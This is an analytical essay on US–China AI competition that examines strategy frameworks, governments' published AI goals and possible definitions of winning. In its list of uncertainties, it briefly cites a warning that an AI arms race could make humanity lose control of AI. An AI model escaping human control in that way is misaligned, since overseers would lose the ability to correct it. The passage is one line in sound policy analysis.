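# Ends and Means in the AI Competition Between Major Powers

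## What a strategy for AI competition has to specify

Major powers compete in artificial intelligence (AI) by developing the technology, using it and shaping its spread abroad to become richer, stronger or safer than their rivals. The United States and China, the main competitors, both support their own AI industries, and the United States also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials often call the contest a race, as the White House did in titling its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", but they rarely explain what the winner would gain. Scholars and practitioners who met at Columbia University that year listed defining objectives among the unresolved questions in American strategy, according to the Institute for Global Politics' *Strategy and Grand Strategy in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

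A few technical terms recur in the debate. The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI, measured by the calculations they can perform. Training produces a model, whose behaviour depends on the numbers inside it, called weights. Whoever has the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In *2028* (2026), the American AI company Anthropic warned that people who download such a model can also remove its safeguards. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across an economy, an army or the world. It can lag well behind invention, so a country may own the best model and make little use of it.

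Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people in nearly every intellectual task. But people use these terms loosely. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe AGI as an AI that could outthink the smartest humans, which is close to what others call superintelligence. A promise to "reach AGI first" can therefore mean different things.

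As of December 2026, the laboratories at or near the frontier are in the United States and China. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. All of them are companies that own what they build. In the United States, companies seem to have the strongest motive and ability to develop powerful AI, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), while the government acts partly as a customer, with military awards to four of them that have a ceiling of $200 million. Chinese firms operate closer to the state. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), remarks that their leaders cannot forget what Beijing did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, when it turned on the technology industry in 2020. In both countries, a government that wants to be ahead has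 to work through firms whose aims only partly match its own.

Both leaders need middle powers as suppliers and customers. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their circuits. Gulf states supply capital. Many countries that don't build frontier models still choose which country's models to buy.

### Ends, ways and means

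American officers learn to analyse strategy with a formula that Arthur Lykke, a retired colonel who taught at the US Army War College, published in 1989. It defines strategy as the sum of ends (objectives), ways (courses of action) and means (instruments). Lykke pictured these as the three legs of a stool, which leans if resources fall short of commitments, and "the angle of tilt represents risk" (quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre). The Pentagon's 2017 manual on joint planning uses the same three terms. In *Rethinking Strategy*, Webb (2019) interviewed Lykke, who said that the stool had come to him in a dream and that two military journals had at first rejected the article. Webb concluded that the model caught on because Lykke edited the War College's strategy textbook and the circumstances of the 1980s favoured it, and that its soundness contributed little to its success.

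In AI competition, ends are the conditions in the world that a strategy aims to bring about. Means include money, compute, export controls and treaties. Ways and means overlap, since an export control is both a course of action and an instrument, so it is simplest to call both means.

The political scientist Jeffrey Meiser's complaint is roughly that a planner can fill in every part of the ends-ways-means formula and still have no reason to expect success. In *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy*, Meiser called the formula "a crutch undermining creative and effective strategic thinking", because it leads people to treat strategy as a matter of having enough resources for the goal. In *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, Meiser (2024) argued that the real danger is strategists wrongly believing that action X will cause result Y. One of the examples is the Biden administration's withdrawal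 from Afghanistan, which rested on the belief that a fast exit would not immediately destabilise the country. Counting troops or aircraft would not have exposed that belief as false. M. L. Cavanaugh, a US Army strategist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, added that the formula leaves out the adversary, because it includes only one's own ends, ways and means.

These critics want strategies to state their causal reasoning explicitly. A theory of victory explains how the means will produce the ends despite a rival's efforts to prevent it. Brad Roberts, in War on the Rocks' *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, describes it as a set of propositions about how and why one side's behaviour will affect the other's in the desired way, and observes that a strategy can align its ends, ways and means without stating this theory. Another essay from the Modern War Institute offers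 a template: if we take action X, the target will respond with Y because of reason Z, and the response will move conditions toward the end we want.

Containment, the American strategy toward the Soviet Union in the Cold War, fits the template. Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, traces its logic to the diplomat George Kennan's judgment that if the United States blocked Soviet expansion, Soviet power would wane because of internal faults that Moscow could not cure. The strategy depended on Moscow's inability to cure those faults, which no inventory of American resources could confirm. Hoffman contrasts containment with Eisenhower's "New Look", which relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation against both large and small challenges and, in Hoffman's view, did not really account for how the adversary might respond.

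Hoffman would still keep Lykke's formula, because even a well-reasoned course of action fails without resources. A reply to Cavanaugh in War Room, the War College's online journal, likewise argued that critics ask too much of the model. That seems fair. The formula is a decent checklist, but the failures that worry Meiser mostly happen to people who have completed it.

### "Stay a year ahead of China in AI"

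This goal leaves nearly all of the strategy unspecified, even though it sounds precise. Anthropic proposed something like it in May 2026, when it argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months at the frontier. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

Ahead in what? Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races between the two countries, including the race to innovate, the race to bring AI into national security organisations and the race to bring it into the economy. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. Suppose that the year refers to the frontier. Estimates of the present gap still disagree:

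| Source | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Asia Society | spring 2026 | two to three months |
| The Harvard Crimson, reporting Jake Sullivan | October 2026 | about six months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3 percent in performance |
| Wang | November 2026 | six to nine months |

The lowest figure in months comes from Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, gave the six-month estimate at a Harvard forum that The Harvard Crimson covered in *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The percentage comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Months and percentages can describe the same gap. If the best score on some test rises by half a point a month, a model six months behind trails by three points, and a writer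 can choose the figure that makes the gap sound larger or smaller. But anyone who promises twelve months has to name the tests and decide whether a laboratory's unreleased models count.

Calling AI competition a "race" makes it easy to skip the question of what the competition is for, since a runner who crosses the finish line is done. Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead, while Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think the race is not worth running, but both deny that there is a finish line. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks advocates of racing what good it would do for their side to get AGI a year or two before China if it then stood by while China caught up.

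Anthropic argues that a twelve-month lead would help democracies set the rules for AI, guard against a shift in the military balance, reduce the pressure on laboratories to skip safety checks, and strengthen the American position in safety talks with China. These purposes conflict. The armed forces must field the new systems before the twelve months are up to gain a military advantage, but safety requires the leader to give up some of its lead by slowing down to test. A government that wants to preserve the lead will be reluctant to do that.

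A government can lengthen its lead by speeding up its own laboratories or by slowing down its rival's. Anthropic puts most weight on slowing the rival, through tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which is training a model to imitate a stronger one by using the stronger model's outputs. It reasons that Chinese laboratories have talent, energy and data but lack compute. Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster, but adoption lengthens a lead at the frontier only indirectly, for example by bringing laboratories more revenue.

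China will react, and in some ways it already has. Sullivan told the Harvard audience that China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, the leading American designer, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, thought the rapid worldwide release of Chinese open-weight models followed the pattern of 5G, drones and solar panels, in which China acquires a technology, builds it at scale and sells it very cheaply abroad. By responding this way, China can let the United States lead at the frontier and compete on how widely its own models are used. The United States might then keep its one-year lead but benefit from it much less than the lead's defenders had hoped.

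A strategy has to specify how to tell whether the policy is working. Meiser recommends writing a theory of failure alongside the theory of success, so that planners consider in advance how they might be wrong. Chip controls can be tested this way. If denying compute preserves a lead, a widening gap in compute should, perhaps after a delay, produce a widening gap in models. Wang reports that the compute gap is still growing and puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's. But according to the Asia Society analysis, the gap between models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington tightened its controls.

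That appears to count against the theory. But Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories keep up because they evade the controls and distil American models, so the remedy is stricter enforcement. Wang's later and larger estimate of the lead could mean that the gap has begun to widen again, or only that Wang measures it differently. The dispute will continue unless the advocates of enforcement say how much they expect the gap to change once enforcement tightens, and by when. Such a change would be a signpost, an observable event chosen in advance to show whether a strategy's assumptions are holding.

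"A year ahead" is an intermediate measure. Chips and export controls are meant to produce the lead, but its purpose is not stated. A fuller version might run as follows. If the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, Chinese laboratories will reach each new level of capability at least a year after American ones, because compute is the input they lack and they cannot replace or smuggle enough of it in time. During that year, American companies and agencies will use the new models to find and repair flaws in their own software, so that no rival can use AI to shut down the country's power grid or banks.

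Keeping the grid and the banks working is an end. Some evidence supports the last step. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A reader can now argue with the strategy, for instance by asking whether a year is long enough for a power station control system that nobody has updated in a decade.

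### Risk and deep uncertainty

Better measurement could settle some of these arguments, such as the size of today's gap. Others concern the future, and there it matters what sort of ignorance a government faces. Under risk, people know the probabilities. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn but has long records of how many do, and can set a premium. If a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *p*, it is worth buying on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. (Lykke's tilting stool involves a looser sense of the word "risk", for any mismatch between resources and commitments.)

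Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. The inequality still holds, but nobody can supply an agreed value for *p*. A government can put rough odds on a new chip factory opening late because companies have built many factories, but it has no such record for superintelligence. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, a contributor to the White House's AI Action Plan compares the two countries to ships on the open sea, headed for a destination they can only dimly imagine, but still thinks it is probably better to arrive first.

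The fuller version of "a year ahead" depends on beliefs about five such matters, as do most other strategies for AI competition.

1. How far and how fast AI will advance is unknown, and a year's lead means little if progress stalls and a great deal if AI comes to speed up its own development.
2. How long a lead lasts is in dispute, and a writer for the Lowy Institute doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence any better than it kept one on the atomic bomb.
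3. What a lead is worth depends on how much wealth and military power it brings, up to the extreme case of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival.
4. What the rival wants is hard to establish, and according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction.
5. Whether anyone can control the most advanced systems is an open question, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes a warning that in an arms race humanity could lose control of AI altogether.

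## The goals governments have stated

The American and Chinese governments have both published goals for AI. A goal is easiest to judge if it has a measure (something observable), a date and a condition (the level or state of affairs that would count as success). American officials write mostly of dominance, which they don't define, and they set numbers mainly for how quickly their own agencies must act. Chinese officials set more targets with dates, but the numbers concern the size of industries and the spread of AI products, so they would not show when China had become the leader.

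### The United States

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House announces a race for "global dominance" in AI and likens it to the space race. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the decade was out, a goal that the public could easily tell had been met or missed. The Action Plan sets no comparable goal. The closest it comes is the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits, but it does not specify whether size means revenue, compute, users or firms.

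Many of the benefits on the White House's list, such as new drugs and new materials, would reach Americans whether or not China had them too. But in setting standards and holding a military edge, one country's gain is at least partly the other's loss.

The plan's dates apply to its means. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are also to regularly compare how far American and foreign security services have adopted AI. This comparison would be a usable measure if someone decided how large a lead in adoption was enough.

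The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) opens by defining a strategy, much as Lykke does, as a realistic plan that connects ends and means. It faults earlier strategies for "vague platitudes". It then lists five core interests abroad, one of which is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". It gives no measure, date or condition for that interest, although it is specific elsewhere. For example, it expects the economy to grow from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s and holds NATO allies to spending 5 percent of GDP on defence.

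A later passage is more useful because it gives a purpose for technological leadership. It describes economic and technological preeminence as the surest long-term way to deter a large war, which makes preeminence a means to peace. It is fairly easy to tell whether peace has held, though it would be hard to prove that AI was the reason.

The 2025 National Security Strategy also rejects "global domination" for the United States, four months after the Action Plan set the goal of global dominance in AI. These positions are compatible if a country can dominate a technology without dominating the countries that use it. But in a quotation at the front of the Action Plan, Trump expects breakthroughs in fields such as AI to "reshape the global balance of power", which makes the distinction harder to maintain.

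The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has the most precise targets. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, it set out to become an "AI-first" force and to accelerate American "Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). The secretary ordered that the latest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Seven flagship projects had six months to give a first demonstration, and their leaders report progress monthly. These targets concern the department's own speed, so meeting or missing them would not show whether it is ahead of the Chinese military. The secretary expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", and the department has set no date for winning it.

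The White House's later *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) raises the aim to a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It gives officials 90 or 120 days for a long list of tasks, from updating the directive on autonomous weapons to writing a training curriculum. It defines eleven terms, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but not "decisive" or "advantage". Both this memorandum and the Pentagon's provide for classified annexes, so officials may have more specific goals than they publish.

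Trump's NSPM-11 replaced the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The earlier memorandum had three objectives: to lead the development of safe and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing it. Biden proposed to judge success partly by American leadership in setting global norms. NSPM-11  concentrates instead on advantage over adversaries, though it keeps duties to protect civil liberties.

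### China

In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan also called for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. These targets imply growth of about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year from 2025 to 2030.

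Those figures don't measure what the goal describes. Chinese firms could sell a trillion yuan's worth of AI that foreigners had invented, or China could host the world's most inventive laboratories while its AI industry stayed small. The planners did acknowledge that China lacked, among other things, high-end chips, original theory and cutting-edge talent.

By August 2025 China's emphasis had shifted to adoption. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), often called the AI Plus opinions, the State Council called for the use of AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government. It wants new-generation smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have fully entered a new stage of economic and social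 development built on AI. The White House's Action Plan describes slow adoption as the bottleneck in the American economy but sets no comparable target.

The State Council does not say what its 70 percent target is a percentage of, and its smart devices include phones, cars and wearables. If officials count everyone who owns a recent phone, ordinary phone replacement will achieve much of the target, and factories could stay as they are. If they count firms that give real tasks to AI agents, 90 percent by 2030 is very ambitious. A follow-up policy for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, is more concrete in one respect, since officials are to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. It also includes the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, but there is no test of leadership in the extract on the website of CSET, the Georgetown University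 research centre that translated it.

In March 2026 China's national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. It is the first such plan since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders pledge "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and other advanced fields. Their economic purpose is growth. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) describes a bet that technology will drive the next phase of development more than consumption does. Their military purpose is what Chinese planners call "intelligentised" warfare, which the defence publisher Janes links to AI, autonomous systems and networked information.

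The plan also calls for core digital industries to reach 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions. That category is much wider than AI, so strong sales of telecoms equipment would help meet the target.

Beijing presents a more cooperative aim to foreign audiences. In July 2025, three days after the White House released the Action Plan, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposes international cooperation on AI centred on the United Nations. The State Council repeated the main ideas a month later in the AI Plus opinions, calling AI an "international public good" and promising to help poorer countries build their own capabilities. These aims have no measurable targets or deadlines.

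### The European Union, Russia and India

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission said it wants Europe to become a global leader in AI and to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Under an older programme, the Digital Decade, the EU aims for 75 percent of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. The EU also wants AI to be "trustworthy" and "human-centric", and its AI Act turns part of that aim into law.

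Vladimir Putin approved a Russian AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Its stated aims are prosperity, national security and a competitive economy, including a leading position in AI. It sets a target of 60 billion roubles in annual sales of AI development services by 2030, up from 12 billion in 2022. The target was worth roughly $650 million at the exchange rate of the time, which is modest for a country that wants to be among the leaders in AI.

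India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 under the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The government wants domestic models, wide access to compute, and applications for public needs such as health and farming. It budgeted about $1.25 billion over five years and set a target of at least 10,000 advanced chips, but did not promise to overtake other countries.

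Where these goals have a measure, it usually captures only part of the ambition:

| Source | Goal | Measure | Date | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, Action Plan | Global dominance in AI | Size of the AI ecosystem, with no unit | None | None |
| White House, security strategy | American technology and standards lead the world | None | None | None |
| Department of War | Military AI dominance | Time from a model's release to its deployment | Continuing | 30 days or less, for speed only |
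| White House, NSPM-11 | Decisive and enduring advantage | None | For administrative tasks only | None |
| State Council, 2017 | World's primary AI innovation centre | Size of the core AI industry | 2030 | Above 1 trillion yuan, for size only |
| State Council, 2025 | AI throughout the economy and society | Penetration of smart devices and agents | 2027 and 2030 | Above 70 and 90 percent |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Global leadership in AI | Core digital industries' share of GDP | 2030 | 12.5 percent, for all digital industries |
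| Global AI Governance Action Plan | International cooperation through the UN | None | None | None |
| European Union | Global leadership in AI | Data centre capacity | Five to seven years from 2025 | At least triple |
| Russia | A leading position in AI | Sales of AI development services | 2030 | 60 billion roubles |
| India | Domestic AI that serves public needs | Number of advanced chips | Five-year programme | At least 10,000 |

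### Goals that pull against each other

The White House wants to export the full American AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications, to every country willing to join its alliance. It also wants to deny adversaries advanced compute. These goals are compatible as long as every buyer is clearly an ally or an adversary and the chips stay where American firms send them. But more exports give smugglers more places to obtain chips, so the Action Plan proposes to verify the location of chips and to monitor more countries.

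Foreign buyers have reasons to hesitate before relying on American AI technology. The National Security Strategy cites Alexander Hamilton for the rule that the United States must never depend on an outside power for core components of its defence, and other governments can apply the same rule to their own dependence on the United States. The Action Plan also includes penalties for partners who supply what American firms may not. Among them are tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Such threats are more effective against buyers who depend on the United States, which gives them more reason to want a second supplier. The Biden administration's proposed worldwide rules on access to compute had already brought a backlash from allies and partners, according to the Center for a New American Security,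 or CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and Trump rescinded them.

China is the hardest case. There is a case for selling it chips if the goal is to keep its developers dependent on American hardware, but every sale helps the rival if compute is what matters. Trade diplomacy has sometimes decided the question. Shortly before the security strategy appeared, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to ease some export controls for a year, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Washington suspended a rule that had extended restrictions to Chinese firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. The concession served the strategy's aim of a mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing but worked somewhat against the aim of denying China technology.

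Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. The White House encourages American ones because they could become global standards, but in the same plan it wants to stop adversaries from free-riding on American innovation, and a Chinese laboratory can download these models as easily as anyone else.

The armed forces face a conflict between speed and control. The secretary wrote in the Department of War's memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". That phrase could refer to AI systems that don't do what people intend, or merely to offices that haven't agreed. But NSPM-11 requires military AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it rigorously. Thirty days might be enough for this testing if the department can examine models before their release. Otherwise it will have to extend the deadline or test less.

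American officials also disagree with their predecessors about talent. The Biden administration made it a national security priority to bring in foreign AI experts. The current National Security Strategy calls for the United States to remain the world's most scientifically advanced country, but rejects opening its labour market in the name of "global talent".

The main conflict among China's goals is between self-reliance and openness. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, finds both in the five-year plan, which aims to make China more self-reliant in science and technology and more open to the outside world. A country can sell abroad while buying little in return, but its customers may also choose self-reliance. The conflict is greater for compute, because the State Council wants both breakthroughs in Chinese AI chips and rapid adoption of AI. A firm under pressure to adopt AI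 by 2027 would rather buy whichever chip works best, even if it is American. The State Council also promises international cooperation on compute, the input that Chinese laboratories lack.

Releasing models openly eases this conflict, because foreigners can use Chinese AI without relying on a Chinese supplier. Open release also gives Beijing less leverage, since a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. The idea of a public good is hard to reconcile with Xi's instruction to scientists in June 2024 to fight on the "front line and main battlefield of international competition" (Williams, *Winning the Defining Contest*, 2025).

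### Is vagueness a fault?

A vague goal is a problem because nobody can be shown to have failed at it. An official who promises dominance can cite whichever ranking looks best that month, and two agencies can both claim to serve the goal while working against each other. Rivals also read these documents, and officials in Beijing who see a goal of "unchallenged" dominance have little reason to assume the mildest meaning.

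One defence of vague goals is that they hold coalitions together. Three presidential advisers signed the Action Plan, one on science, one on AI and cryptocurrency, and one on national security. An official who wants American chips in every data centre in the world and one who wants to keep them from China can both endorse "dominance". The first might object if the plan defined success as the widest possible gap between the two countries' best models, and the second might object if it defined success as the American share of the world chip market.

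In China, loosely stated goals also prompt ministries, local governments and state-owned companies to act. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, DigiChina's analysts wrote that the 2017 plan was full of "vagaries and grandiose ambitions" but contained real signals. Within five months, the industry ministry had issued a three-year plan with some concrete metrics, which the same group translated in *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*. Local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, according to Williams, and cities compete to carry out what the central government seems to want. After Xi began to promote "new productive forces", even Moutai, a state-owned distiller, set up funds to invest in chips and biotechnology.

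Exact targets can also become outdated. The State Council's headline list of technologies to advance by 2020 included big-data intelligence and swarm intelligence, but not the large language models that now lead the field. People also learn to adjust their behavior to meet a target. The Pentagon intends to fund its AI projects mainly according to how much people use them and how they affect missions, which gives every office a reason to increase its usage.

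These are good reasons to keep a founding document general, as long as ministries or departments then make its goals exact. Chinese ministries do this for industry and adoption, and the Pentagon does it for speed. But none of the published goals specifies how far ahead the country should be, in what, or for what purpose. A coalition that agrees only on a word will split when an exporter applies for a licence to ship chips to China, because the government must either grant or refuse it. Officials could justify either decision as serving "dominance", so the outcome may depend on who has the president's attention at the time or on what Beijing offers in trade talks.

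Even a government that wants to keep its options open needs some precision. If it might switch from withholding chips to selling them, it needs to know what would make it switch, such as Chinese chips reaching a certain share of the Chinese market. Officials may have written such thresholds into the classified annexes, but the companies and allies whose cooperation the policy requires have to plan from the public text.

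## What winning could mean

A leader who wanted a more definite goal than "dominance" could choose among at least seven. Three concern AI itself: reaching superintelligence first, holding a lasting lead at the frontier, and having most of the world use one's own AI stack. The other four concern what AI might do for a country: make it richer, keep it militarily secure, help its political values prevail, or let it live alongside its rival without a catastrophe. Each goal depends on a different belief about AI, and a policy that serves one may do nothing for another.

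| End state | Measure | Belief about AI behind it | Reached when | Lost when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to superintelligence | Range of tasks at which the best system beats human experts, and the rival's distance behind | AI can speed up its own development until a small head start becomes overwhelming | One country has such a system and no rival is close | The rival gets there first, or soon after |
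| Lasting lead | Gap between the two countries' best models | The leader can outrun both copying and independent work | Never finally; the gap only holds for another year | The gap falls below a stated minimum |
| World runs on one's stack | Share of AI use at each layer of the stack | Customers find it hard to switch, which gives suppliers influence | 80 percent of the world uses it | 80 percent uses the rival's |
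| Largest productivity gain | Growth in output per hour above its earlier trend | Wide adoption matters more than owning the best model | Productivity rises faster than the rival's for years | The rival gains more |
| Favourable military balance | Likely results of particular conflicts | AI changes who would win, and armed forces can absorb it | The rival expects an attack to fail | The rival expects an attack to succeed |
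| Political values prevail | Censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, at home and abroad | AI carries the politics of whoever builds it or sets its rules | Free societies keep their freedoms and others gain some | Repression spreads, including at home |
| Coexistence without catastrophe | Serious AI accidents, attacks and crises | Shared dangers outweigh what either side could gain by winning | Never finally; another year passes safely | A catastrophe happens |

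### How superior AI can fail to pay off

A country could reach any of the first three ends and be no better off. They are attractive partly because they seem easier to measure than security or prosperity. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), the analyst Andrew Lohn argues that neither developing nor deploying AI is a sufficient goal, and that policymakers should aim for larger victories, such as economic or military ones, with AI as an enabling technology.

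Lohn describes four stages between AI superiority and "winnings". A country has to develop superior AI, deploy it, gain a specific competitive advantage from it, and have a theory of victory to turn that advantage into profit or military success. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has an 80 percent chance of getting through each stage once it has got through the one before. Its chance of getting through all four is about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A country could therefore be very likely to build the best model and still probably not get the profit or military success it wanted.

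At the third stage, Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage and asks how much superior AI would add to each. The effect can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive, a range Lohn illustrates with cases from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so a superintelligent player would have no advantage over a careful child. In chess, a modern engine beats the best human almost every time. A trading program becomes counterproductive if competitors learn to predict its orders and buy ahead of it.

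Lohn expects AI to be decisive in a limited number of uses. Adversaries will find countermeasures, and many contests depend on things AI doesn't supply. For example, a program that designs a missile in a day is not much help if the factory takes three years to build. Superiority in AI may also be too small and brief to produce many decisive advantages.

The last stage has six categories of theory of victory, including cooperation, dominance and denial. Cooperation means seeking gains that all sides can share, for instance by spreading the supply chain across partners and distributing the rewards widely. Dominance means that a stronger competitor imposes its will on a weaker one that can do little about it. Lohn calls it the main American approach to AI, for companies as well as in geopolitics. Denial means preventing adversaries from achieving their goals, which the United States has tried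 to do by controlling exports and protecting intellectual property.

These theories need different tests. Denial can succeed even if the United States gains nothing for itself. Export controls that keep the Chinese military from fielding a weapon have worked, whether or not the American military fields one like it. Dominance succeeds only if the weaker side gives way, and a high market share doesn't prove that it will.

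Lohn's categories apply to each use of AI separately, so a government could in principle cooperate on cancer drugs and practise denial in cyberwarfare. Combining the two is harder in practice, because the same chips and often the same models are used for both.

### Ends that concern AI itself

Even the race to superintelligence has no discrete finish line, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on whether states could deter one another from building artificial superintelligence. Supremacy would depend on the gap in capabilities, so the United States would not automatically gain it by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

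The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap a head start produces. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months in both countries, and China trails by *t* months. The American systems then score 2^(*t*/*d*) times as high. With a six-month lead and a doubling every twelve months, the ratio is about 1.4. If AI took over AI research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean a ratio of 64. That is why people who expect AI to accelerate its own development care so much about being first. Their argument assumes that China keeps trailing by six months and that a score 64 times as high brings a comparable increase in power. Lohn's chain gives reason to doubt the second assumption.

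This end is also the most alarming to a rival. The IAPS paper includes the premise that if the United States alone has superintelligence, China will expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power. A government that believes this has very strong reasons to prevent its rival from winning.

A lasting lead is a more modest goal, but its size and duration need to be specified. The previous sections showed how hard it is to agree on the size, and advocates rarely say how long the lead should last. A lead meant to get through a dangerous period, such as the time it takes to repair vulnerable software, needs to last only until that period ends, while permanent supremacy would require effort indefinitely.

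The third end has the best-known test. Kahl and Mitre report that David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, said the United States would be winning if 80 percent of the world used the American tech stack and losing if 80 percent used Chinese technology. This test at least sets a number that the United States could fail to reach, but it is unclear what the 80 percent would measure. A hospital in Nairobi might run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in a data centre that a Gulf state paid for. It would count for the United States at one layer of the stack and for China at another. The share also depends on whether one counts people, countries or spending. Kahl and Mitre write that the American strategy of following market forces favours wealthy partners, while China offers poorer countries subsidised infrastructure and "good enough" systems. The United States could therefore collect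 80 percent of the money while most governments in Africa used Chinese systems.

The test also doesn't cover the wide range of results between winning and losing, where the outcome may be most likely to fall. If the American stack accounted for 55 percent of use worldwide and the Chinese stack for 35 percent, neither side would have won or lost.

Supporters of this end think adoption will decide the contest. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, argues that the United States must win "the race for global adoption" on quantity and price as well as performance. Adoption matters strategically if customers cannot easily leave, because a supplier can then threaten to cut them off or shape the rules they follow. Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI has the network effects that would lock in an early lead. A social network is hard to leave because one's friends are on it, but a company that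 uses a language model to sort invoices can often change to a cheaper one without anyone else having to switch. Chips and data centres are harder to replace, so Sacks's test, if it is worth keeping, probably makes more sense for these lower layers of the stack than for models.

### Ends that concern wealth, security and values

A country pursuing productivity would judge AI by what it does for the economy. CNAS (2025) argues that the country that gains most from AI, economically and militarily, will not necessarily be the one that develops the most advanced models fastest. The biggest beneficiary may be neither the United States nor China. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* describes other countries as key players and says that winning depends on many factors.

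A government that wants to win the economic race may want its economy to gain a lot from AI, or to gain more than its rival's. Suppose AI adds 2 percent a year to American output and 3 percent to Chinese output. After ten years the American economy is about 22 percent larger than it would have been, and China's about 34 percent. Americans are much richer, so a government that wants prosperity has succeeded. But China's economy is about 10 percent larger relative to America's than it would have been, so a government that wants power may believe it has failed. Officials who speak of "winning" the race have usually not said which they mean. The difference matters in practice because American companies that sell useful software to China raise output in both countries.

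Economists would have to estimate how much of any change in output per hour came from AI, since it also changes with energy prices, investment and the business cycle. Ideally, a government would choose the method before it knows the result.

Defence ministries want something closer to a favourable military balance than to "military AI dominance". In a RAND Corporation report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine how AI could affect four competitions in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. AI's military effects could be measured in these terms. If AI helps armies find targets more than it helps them hide, large ships and fixed bases become more vulnerable, regardless of who has the better model. If it makes swarms of cheap drones effective, the country with more factories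 benefits. AI could therefore weaken the United States' military position even if the country leads in the technology. Heitzenrater and colleagues suggest that the American military might have to make important changes to how it operates to exploit AI.

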